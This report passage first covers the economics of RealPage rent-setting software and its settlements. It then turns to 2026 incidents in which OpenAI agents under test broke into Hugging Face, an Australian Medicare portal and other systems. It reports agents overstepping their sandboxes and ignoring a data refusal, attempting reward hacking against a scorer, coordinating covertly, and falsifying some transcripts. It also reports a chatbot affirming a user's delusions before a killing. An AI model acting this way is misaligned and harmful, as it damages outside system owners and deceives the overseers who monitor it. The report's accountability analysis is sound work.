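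Some of their findings are favourable to the software. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it cut their rents and filled more flats than similar buildings nearby. In the later recovery, those buildings charged more and had more empty flats. Both patterns could simply mean that the software responds faster to the market. The Council's estimate deliberately excludes the effect of responding faster, so it doesn't measure the software's overall effect on rents. In Seattle, for example, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the software lowered its users' rents on balance in 2009 but raised them by 2019.

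They also found that users charged more and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where many other buildings had the same software. Faster responses alone would not cause both, though a local rise in landlords' costs could.

To separate these explanations, they estimated tenants' demand in ten cities and calculated the mark-up landlords would charge if they were competing and the mark-up if they were coordinating. Subtracting each mark-up from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's cost. The estimate based on the correct assumption should not change with factors that affect only competition. For instance, a new building across the street weakens a landlord's pricing power but doesn't reduce the cost of cleaning the stairs.

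For 2009 to 2017, coordination among users of the same software fitted the data better than competition did. The test statistics were 2.93 for RealPage's product and 2.67 for LRO, which another company owned at the time. Values above 1.96 are significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. After RealPage bought LRO in 2017, the test for full coordination among all of RealPage's clients was inconclusive.

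Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the average monthly rent by $24.90 in 2019, or by $53.10 if RealPage's products set rents jointly. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) present the higher figure as the main result, with the warning that it is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Rents can become coordinated without anyone intending it. For example, software that underestimates how many tenants leave when rents rise will recommend rents that are too high to every client.

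Critics of the lawsuits cite an estimate of roughly 1.5%, which is the lower figure divided by a rent of $1,660. The table shows how the national total changes with the estimate used.

| Estimate | Cost per home per month | Homes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, 2023 | $70 | 4.5 million | $3.8 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, products priced as one, 2019 | $53 | 4.2 million | $2.7 billion |
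| Council's total with 1.5% in place of 4% | $26 | 4.5 million | $1.4 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, products priced separately, 2019 | $25 | 4.2 million | $1.3 billion |

(Calder-Wang and Kim give the last total as $1.5 billion, but their own monthly figure of $105 million implies $1.3 billion.)

Replacing 4% with 1.5% lowers the Council's total by $2.4 billion, but this adjustment is rough. The 1.5% comes from ten cities in 2019, while the Council's figure covers the whole country in 2023. The percentage also depends on how many nearby buildings share the software, so it may differ in other cities. Like the Council, Calder-Wang and Kim leave out higher rents in buildings without the software, so they regard their total as a lower bound.

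### When the neighbouring buildings are full

Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords gain little from coordinating rents. A landlord normally hesitates to raise the rent because tenants can move to a competitor, but a competitor with no empty flats can't take them. Average occupancy in US apartments was 94.3% in February 2026. In the paper's simulations, the gap between coordinated and independent rents shrinks when buildings are nearly full most of the time.

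A rough calculation with the Council's figures supports this argument. In the example above, independent pricing lowers the group's rents by 4%. At an elasticity of 4.16, this would attract about 17% more tenants, but at 94.3% occupancy there is room for only 6% more. A cut of about 1.5%, or $25, would fill every flat, and independent landlords would have no reason to cut further. The Council's formula has no limit on the number of flats, so $70 may well be too high. The true figure could still exceed $25, because other landlords would probably cut their rents too, and filling the buildings would take a larger cut.

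Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing data can lower rents. A landlord who knows that a competitor has empty flats may cut rents to win tenants, and better forecasts make landlords less tempted to keep a flat empty in the hope of a richer tenant. These effects are plausible, but they are predictions from a theoretical model. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents where more buildings shared the same software, in data where occupancy averaged 93%.

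Two of the four authors, Froeb and Tschantz, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, as the article discloses. For a landlord with 100,000 homes, a gain of $26 a month per home comes to about $31 million a year, before any loss from extra empty homes. Yet the article suggests that the gain from coordination is probably too small for landlords to bother with.

### Petrol stations in Germany

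Doane and colleagues contrast apartments with German petrol stations, which can usually serve a competitor's customers. They cite a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised margins by roughly 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted them.

The 28% is a rise in margin, which is only part of the price, so it can't be compared directly with 1.5% of rent. If a station's margin were a tenth of the pump price (an invented share), a 28% higher margin would raise the price by 2.8%. In the worked example for rents, the Council's $70 raises the landlord's mark-up by 20%, and a 1.5% rise in rent would raise it by about 7%. The effects in the two markets therefore differ, but by much less than the gap between 28% and 1.5%.

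Calder-Wang and Kim report that, in the petrol study, prices rose in markets with two stations but not where a station had no competitor. An algorithm that was only better at judging demand should have changed prices in both kinds of market. The rent studies lack this comparison, which is hard to make because apartment buildings almost always have competitors.

### Is a higher rent an externality?

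An economist could object that none of these totals measures an externality in the strict sense. The tenant has signed a contract with the landlord, whereas Pigou's factory neighbours had no contract with anyone. The landlord also receives the extra $70, so the money isn't lost. Calder-Wang and Kim describe rent increases as transfers from renters to owners. Economists call an effect on others that works only through prices a pecuniary externality, and in a competitive market they don't usually count it as a loss to society.

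The first reply is that coordinated rents also leave flats empty. Suppose that 98 of a landlord's 100 flats would be let at the independent rent of $1,680, and 94 at the coordinated rent of $1,750 (the occupancy figures are invented). Coordination then transfers $6,580 a month from the 94 tenants to the landlord. It also leaves four more flats empty, although people would have paid about $1,715 a month for each and letting one would have cost the landlord only $1,329. The difference, about $1,540 a month across the four flats, is lost to tenants and landlord alike.

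On these numbers, renters lose about $6,700 a month and society as a whole loses less than a quarter of that. The $3.8 billion is therefore an estimate of what tenants overpaid. It would be wrong to add it to the cost of noise or crashes, where nobody receives a matching gain.

This case also differs from that of the gasworks that lost customers to electric lighting, where competition brought prices closer to cost and customers gained. Here, coordination moves rents further from cost.

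The second reply is that a tenant agrees to a lease but has no say in whether the landlord and its competitors use the same software, and may not know that they do. The tenant therefore bears an externality by the definition we have used. Tenants of landlords who don't use the software are even further removed from that decision. A reader may reasonably care about both the transfer and the lost lettings, so reporting them separately matters more than whether we call the result an externality.

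The distinction does affect the remedy. A Pigouvian tax reduces an activity that people do too much, such as driving down a side street. Landlords who coordinate let too few flats, and a tax on each letting would reduce the number further. A better remedy is to make them set rents independently, as the settlements try to do.

### Settlements and limits on data

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that the agreement bars software from using competitors' sensitive data that are less than a year old or relate to active leases. Doane and colleagues add that RealPage may no longer model areas smaller than a state. According to Reed Smith, the company must also redesign some pricing features and accept a monitor. Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, settled separately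 with nine states for $7 million.

These limits mainly restrict the data that goes into the software. If rents rose because landlords could see each other's current data, the limits should help. If they rose because the software maximised its clients' joint revenue, it could in principle keep doing so with older data. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate these two effects.

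Researchers can also use the settlement to test the estimates. In the areas where RealPage had the most clients, rents should fall relative to trend if the Council is right and the limits work, and stay the same or rise if Doane and colleagues are right. If rents don't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because coordination may never have raised rents or the limits may have failed to stop it.

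In the renters' class action, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359.925 million. Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by one of the renters' law firms, says the case continues against other defendants. Sources disagree about whether RealPage has settled. Rental Housing Journal's *11 Apartment Owners To Pay $218 Million To Settle Rent Price-Fixing Suit* reports that RealPage signed an agreement with the renters in January 2026, while IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* says that claims against it continue. The official site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants.

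The settlements are a poor guide to how large the harm was, because both sides settled to avoid the risk of a trial and the court never decided who was right. IBTimes UK reports that about $222 million will remain after lawyers' fees and expenses, before administration costs. Spread over 4.5 million homes, that is about $49 per home for seven years, less than the Council's estimate for a single month. The payout plan assumes overcharges of 2 to 13%, depending on the market. Even the lowest figure is above 1.5%, but the plan uses these percentages to divide the money, and they are not court findings.

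In July 2026 a judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents, because the private settlements covered those claims (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). The District of Columbia's trial against RealPage and landlords was due in March 2027 but no longer has a date (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

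### State bans and RealPage's challenge

New York made it unlawful for landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. On 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing this provision against landlords.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the court considered the provision too broad because it covered software using only public data. A landlord could have broken the law by following a consultant's advice based on published rents. The court treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech, which governments may restrict if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. The court called the decision a "close call", according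 to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026).

The order leaves in force a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete, and that ban covers suppliers of rent-setting software. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and ordinary antitrust law still applies. The attorney general asked the court on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request (Monterose (2026), in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

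California and Connecticut have also passed laws on pricing algorithms. California's applies when firms use a shared algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. New Jersey's ban takes effect on 1 July 2027. It depends on competitors' nonpublic information and parallel pricing, so Lowenstein Sandler expects it to be harder to challenge on the grounds that succeeded in New York. Information counts as nonpublic unless it is available for free, and a supplier can't avoid the ban by mixing nonpublic information with public data.

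## Finding and reporting harm after release: AI agents in other people's systems

Someone whose computer an AI agent has entered may never learn of it, and an owner who notices an intruder may not be able to tell whose agent it was. In 2026, agents from OpenAI got into systems belonging to outsiders, in most known cases while the company was training or testing the models. Many of these agents were not finished products, but that makes little difference to the owners, who had no part in the tests.

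### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

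According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data and collected credentials for other services, including the company's internal messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

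Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Neither company's account gives the cost of this work. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, so the sum is not an estimate of the damage.

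Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's. The team then switched to an open model that it could run on its own machines.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July OpenAI's staff linked it to the attack and contacted Hugging Face again.

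OpenAI says that what the agents did to its own systems, not to Hugging Face's, triggered the alert. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn who had attacked it.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services, two of them to relay or store material for the attack. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised to notify the owners of those services directly. The account holders would hear about the intrusion only if the services told them.

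### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia was less conspicuous than the attack on Hugging Face. The agent was researching public spending on medicines and was refused data it had requested. It then entered an old portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), it copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. The statistics were totals rather than individual records, and Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence of access to personal information.

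The intrusion took place on 18 June. OpenAI found it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing the activity of models in training. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 30 days after finding the intrusion and 84 days after it took place.

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and the intrusion did not come up. When OpenAI did email the agency, it used a mailbox that staff check once a day. That can account for only about one of the 84 days, though critics objected to the choice. The email's wording may have mattered more, because it began by notifying the agency of a security vulnerability, which is what such a mailbox normally receives, before describing what OpenAI's model had done on the server.

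In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another intrusion, into a crime research database. In all, OpenAI's agents had accessed at least four Australian government sites.

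### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI did not find every incident itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, describes one found by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany. He found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May, two months before the main attack, and used them to probe the site. Two outside experts agreed with him, though there was no sign that the probing had led to a break-in. OpenAI's August report had mentioned the theft of one user's credential, but researchers thought the activity went further.

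OpenAI's responsibility for an incident at RubyGems, a library of software packages for programmers, is less certain. The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, traced the activity to OpenAI's agents. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the group found it. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents that outsiders reported, but Reuters doesn't say whether RubyGems is one of them.

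| Affected party | First to notice | Known damage | Delay before OpenAI told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Commands run on 41 workers; private code and data copied | 9 days |
| Services Australia, June | OpenAI | Unpublished statistics and internal files copied | 84 days |
| New South Wales crime database | OpenAI | Unauthorised access | Up to 48 hours |
| Hugging Face, May | Independent researcher | Two user accounts taken over | More than 3 months for the probing |

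The table covers only incidents that somebody found. A method biologists use to count fish in a lake can give a rough estimate of how many were missed. Suppose an operator finds 20 incidents, outside researchers independently find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The operator found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it also found about half of all incidents, there were about 40, of which 15 are on neither list. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists and make the searches look more thorough than they are.

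Such an estimate requires operators to publish what they find. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Outsiders can't check that statement without access to the records.

### How far the reward explains the attack

In ExploitGym, an agent passes a task by exploiting a flaw in a program and retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated and reached a different conclusion.

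Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the task, but expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They then looked for information about the scorer, which they hoped Hugging Face had.

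Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. An AI model classified these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications carefully. The two motives also overlap, so the exact split is uncertain.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the check the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not test how an agent had obtained the text, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. An operator who asked only which harmful actions would raise the reward would therefore not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face. Operators also have to ask which actions an agent might wrongly expect to raise the reward.

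The harm to Hugging Face therefore came from attempted reward hacking, not from a side effect of doing the task. OpenAI had its own reason to prevent cheating, since it can't measure a model's abilities with a test the model cheated on, but that reason is the same however much the cheating harms others.

The reward may have had more influence during training than during the test. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes cheated in training, for instance by copying a hidden program that they were supposed to recreate. The high reward they received for cheating made them more likely to do it again. During one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly tried to probe the surrounding computer systems.

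We would expect that pattern if the reward caused the behaviour, but nobody has reported a comparison with the same model trained without rewarding the cheats. The evidence also comes only from OpenAI, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed with the company on a scope that excluded the causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

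A simple desire for a higher score doesn't explain some of the agents' conduct. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to give other agents information about the scorer. OpenAI suspects that this cooperation came from training on tasks where agents are supposed to work together. If so, a reward still produced it, but a different one from the test score. A few agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds, which shows that the reward did not determine what each agent did.

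### Broken tests and missing monitors

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Excluding tasks that can't be solved, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, would have removed much of the reason to cheat.

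The test setting also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The training was the same in both cases, so the reward can't account for the difference. If a 100-fold reduction had applied evenly to the July attack, about 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700. Hugging Face would still have been at risk, because one agent can be enough to break in.

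OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors available in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the attack.

Somebody also has to act on what better monitors detect. An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, before the Medicare intrusion and the July attack. The people leading the response to an outage in early July did not understand how the agents were communicating, and OpenAI restarted the tests.

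The reward is a good explanation for what the agents were looking for and why the harm to Hugging Face did not stop them. Unsolvable tasks gave many of them a reason to look outside the test, and the lack of monitoring let the attack continue for days. The Medicare case suggests that repairing ExploitGym would not be enough, because the agent in that case was doing ordinary research. A reward for completing the research could explain why it ignored a refusal, but OpenAI has not published a comparable analysis of that agent's reasoning.

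To protect the owners of other systems, fixing isolation and monitoring is more urgent than retraining the model. An operator can stop a test as soon as an alarm goes off, whereas retraining takes much longer and may not remove the behaviour. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Records that lead back to an operator

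Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack but could not tell which company's model had produced them. The two companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agents by combining their records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

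An operator can make this match faster by keeping a record of every outside address its agents contact, with the time and the test or training run. An owner who has been attacked could then send the operator a time and an address to search for. The operator would not have to reveal the rest of its records.

The agents must not be able to edit these records. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI states in its technical report that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log, but an outside investigator would want to know which log is reliable.

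Identifying an agent's operator only helps the owner of an affected system if the owner can reach someone there. Hugging Face is well known, and its staff already dealt with OpenAI. Reuters also mentions a dormant German wiki among the sites that OpenAI's agents allegedly affected, and its owner may have no security team or OpenAI account. A usable contact route would let people report harm without an account, send the report to someone who can search the records, and promise an answer by a fixed date, even if the answer is no.

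Operators also need a way to notify the people whose systems their agents have entered. The notice should state at the top that the operator's agent entered the recipient's system, then give the dates, what the agent read or changed, and a person to call. If nobody confirms receipt within a day, the operator should telephone.

### What a deadline can and can't do

A notification deadline usually starts when the operator learns of an incident, so it can shorten only the delay after that point. In the Medicare case, the total delay was 84 days. A 72-hour deadline starting on 11 August would have cut it to 57 days, and a 15-day deadline would have cut it to 69. Neither deadline would have made a difference in the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI contacted the company on the day it made the connection.

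Monitoring shortens the period before discovery, which was the longer one in both cases. A reporting deadline without a duty to monitor could even discourage operators from looking, since the deadline doesn't start to run until they find something. One remedy is to count from when the operator should have known, for example when the first alert appeared or an employee first raised a concern.

It is usually better for an operator to warn an outsider early, describing the incident as suspected and sending a correction if necessary, than to wait until it is certain. A false warning takes the recipient some hours to check, whereas silence can leave stolen credentials in use for weeks.

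### Reporting duties in force and planned

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

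California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the types of incident it covers involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A case where an agent copies files from a statistics portal could easily fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

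New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a limit of 72 hours.

| Law | In force | Time limit for telling the authority | Duty to tell the people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Without undue delay | No |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
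| Australia, planned law | Not yet | "Immediately" | Not specified |

Data-protection laws can require organisations to tell people when somebody gains access to their personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, this duty falls on the organisation that decides how the data are used. When an AI agent enters someone else's system, that would usually be the system's owner, which can't tell anyone about an intrusion it doesn't know of.

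Australia announced in November that it would accept every recommendation from its review of the Medicare incident. The more than 15 recommendations include compulsory, immediate reporting when a model misbehaves or causes a cyber incident. Infobae notes that the announcement gives no time limits or penalties and doesn't define when a model is out of control. In *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, Computertrends adds that the government plans to introduce the legislation next year, that a new regulator will be able to impose sanctions, and that for now companies decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty.

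In the Medicare case, a report to the government would also have been a report to the victim. The owner of a private website would benefit from a report only if the regulator passed it on, or if the law also required the developer to contact the owner.

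## Making the operator pay, and what affected people can do themselves

People who learn whose system harmed them still have to get the operator to stop or to pay. In Coase's ideal case, they would negotiate. Suppose 200 households on a side street would each pay $100 a year to get rid of an app's traffic, and the operator would reroute it for $5,000. Removing the traffic is worth $20,000 a year to the households together, so a deal should be possible. But each household gets the quiet street whether or not it contributes, so many will leave their neighbours to pay. Someone also has to organise the collection and find a person at the company who can agree to the change.

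A town council can solve part of this problem by acting for all its residents, but no council can act for the people discussed in chatbot conversations, because they live far apart and mostly don't know they have anything in common.

### Leonia slows its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is near one of the bridges into New York City. When the highway was busy, Waze directed growing numbers of drivers through the town. In 2018 Leonia closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, but a judge ruled the closures invalid that August.

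Kulynych and colleagues proposed a different response, a tool they call a protective optimization technology. Without the operator's cooperation, affected people use it to change what the system senses, so that the system does them less harm while optimising its usual reward. Leonia, for example, would make the shortcut slow enough that an app that selects the fastest route would leave drivers on the highway.

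They modelled the town as a graph with 251 junctions and 661 road segments. Each segment (x,y) takes a time t(x,y) to drive. Cars leave the highway at point a and return to it at point b, and the same journey on the highway takes t*. The task is to

minimise the sum of c(x,y)·μ(x,y) over all segments, so that every path from a to b takes at least t*

Here μ is 1 if the town slows a segment and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of slowing it, taken to be the segment's length. The town could slow a segment with speed bumps, stop signs, traffic lights or a lower speed limit. Mathematicians call this problem shortest-path network interdiction, and standard software can solve it.

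A small example with invented numbers shows what the software looks for. Every shortcut through a village starts on the same street, which takes 1 minute, and continues on one of two others, which take 3 minutes each. The highway takes 4.5 minutes, so the village has to add half a minute to each shortcut. If it can increase a street's travel time by up to 50%, slowing the shared street is enough. If the limit is 25%, slowing the shared street adds only a quarter of a minute, so the village has to slow the other two instead.

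The table gives the results for Leonia.

| Most the town may slow a segment | Quickest way through town | Highway speed at which cars start to divert |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.0 minutes | 31 mph |
| 25% | 5.1 minutes | 26 mph |
| 75% | About 7 minutes | 19 mph |

The 7 minutes is 4 minutes plus 75%. Kulynych and colleagues calculated this from maps and estimated driving times, and didn't test the changes on real streets. They assumed that Waze diverts cars whenever the route through town is quicker. They note that the method fails when highway traffic stops, because the route through town is then better whatever the streets are like.

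Even before any roads are slowed, cars divert through Lieusaint, a larger town in France, only when the highway slows to 16 mph. Slowing segments of the town's roads by up to 75% lowers that threshold to about 10 mph.

### Who pays for the slower streets

Residents drive on the slowed streets too. Making a segment take 75% longer to drive cuts the speed on a 25 mph street to about 14 mph. Kulynych and colleagues measured the delay to residents as the increase in the quickest travel time between two points in town, averaged over all pairs of points. No trip can take more than 75% longer, and most would lengthen by less because the town treats only some segments. The average delay was much higher with the 75% limit than with smaller ones, and higher in Lieusaint than in Leonia. The average gives a trip between two quiet corners the same weight as the drive to the fire station, so a real town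 would want to weight trips by how often people make them and how urgent they are.

Another weakness of slowdowns is that drivers lose time instead of paying money that somebody else could use. In the two-road example, a toll worth 14 minutes kept the share of drivers on the side street at the best level, 30%. Speed bumps that add 14 minutes would produce the same share but raise no money.

| Measure on the side street | Share of drivers using it | Total cost per driver, in minutes |
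|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28 |
| Bumps that add 14 minutes | 30% | 22.4 |
| Bumps that add 20 minutes | 0 | 20 |
| Toll worth 14 minutes | 30% | 18.2 |

If a town's only option is to slow its streets, it should therefore slow them enough to keep out all through traffic. Kulynych and colleagues set the same aim. The comparison leaves out residents' own trips, which could reverse the result on a street that residents use heavily.

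Some of the cars kept out of Leonia may go through the next town instead. If 300 cars avoid Leonia and 100 of them use similar streets next door, a third of the harm has only moved. The neighbouring town can respond with speed bumps of its own, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that contests like this favour whoever has the most knowledge and money. A county or state that planned the changes for all its towns could count the displaced cars, though it would need more data than Leonia did.

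### Changing what the system learns

People without control over streets can sometimes change the data a system uses. Kulynych and colleagues list earlier examples, including researchers who used simulated devices to make Waze register false traffic jams, and Uber drivers who switched off the app together to push up fares.

The paper's second case concerns applicants whom a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan. Volunteers take out carefully chosen loans and repay them, so that the software learns that similar people are good customers. In a simulation based on 1,000 German loan records, adding ten such loans, 1.25% of the training data, reduced the number of wrongly refused applicants in the target group by nine, or by seven when other people were also taking out loans.

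The software also approved more people who would not repay, particularly from the seventh added loan onwards. That moves part of the harm to the bank, which may respond by tightening its rules. The volunteers would also need money and access to data close to the bank's training data.

Faked traffic jams have a similar drawback, since they mislead drivers who have done nothing wrong. These methods suit people who know which system affects them and can influence its inputs. The sister in the chatbot example can do neither, so she would have to rely on the law or the operator.

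### What an injured outsider has to prove

A person who sues for negligence usually has to show four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, they suffered an injury, and the breach caused it. The table applies these four elements to three people who never used the system that harmed them.

| Element | Resident of a side street | Suzanne Adams, killed by her son after he used ChatGPT | Owner of a server that an AI agent entered |
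|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Doubtful, because drivers may lawfully use a public road | Disputed, because another person did the killing | Plausible if the operator could foresee a break-in |
| Breach | The operator knew of the harm and kept the route | The suits allege that the design was unsafe | Poor isolation or monitoring |
| Causation | Needs records of which cars followed the app | Needs a comparison with a chatbot that did not agree with him | Fairly clear once logs identify the agent |
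| Injury | Real, but small for each household | Death | Repair costs and copied data |

A resident with a strong case may still not find it worth suing. If an app costs a household $100 a year, no lawyer will take that household's claim on its own, and residents bringing a class action would have to prove how much of the traffic came from the app.

American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 to decide whether a defendant was careless. The defendant was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have been expected to prevent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a safeguard stops a chatbot from confirming delusions about a named person. Each year it would cost $2 million and prevent an expected $1.5 million of harm to users and $3.5 million to other people. An operator that counts only harm to users will find the safeguard too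 expensive, but a court that counts the full $5 million will find the operator careless for not adopting it.

The company's financial incentive to prevent the harm also depends on how the court divides the blame. If a jury assigns it 20% of the responsibility and the law makes it pay only that share, it can expect to pay $1 million a year. That is less than the $2 million safeguard would cost, even though the safeguard would prevent the whole $5 million loss.

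### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o.

The two estates have sued OpenAI separately. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed in a California state court on 11 December 2025, as Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* reported. Soelberg's estate, represented by Emily Lyons, filed in federal court on 29 December. Both suits claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, and that it broke California's unfair competition law.

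According to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*, the Lyons complaint quotes a reply in which ChatGPT assured Soelberg he wasn't crazy and called his vigilance "fully justified". Adams had been upset that he turned off her printer, which blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him the printer was a surveillance device. He came to believe she had tried to poison him. The complaint blames the chatbot's tendency to agree with users and a memory feature that carried earlier conversations into later ones. None of these allegations has been tested at trial.

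One of the two legal routes the suits use is strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. California has allowed injured bystanders to use this route since 1969, when its Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product. But *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service and may not accept that a language model is a product.

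The article argues that the negligence claims will probably depend on causation and the details of each case. Lyons says the killing would not have happened without Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. Yet her complaint also describes him as a troubled man who had struggled with alcohol and was "more than ready to believe" what he read. OpenAI could argue that he would have become dangerous anyway. The useful comparison would be with what he would have done if the chatbot had questioned his beliefs, which nobody can observe. The conversations from his last days would help, but the lawyers were still seeking them when the federal suit began.

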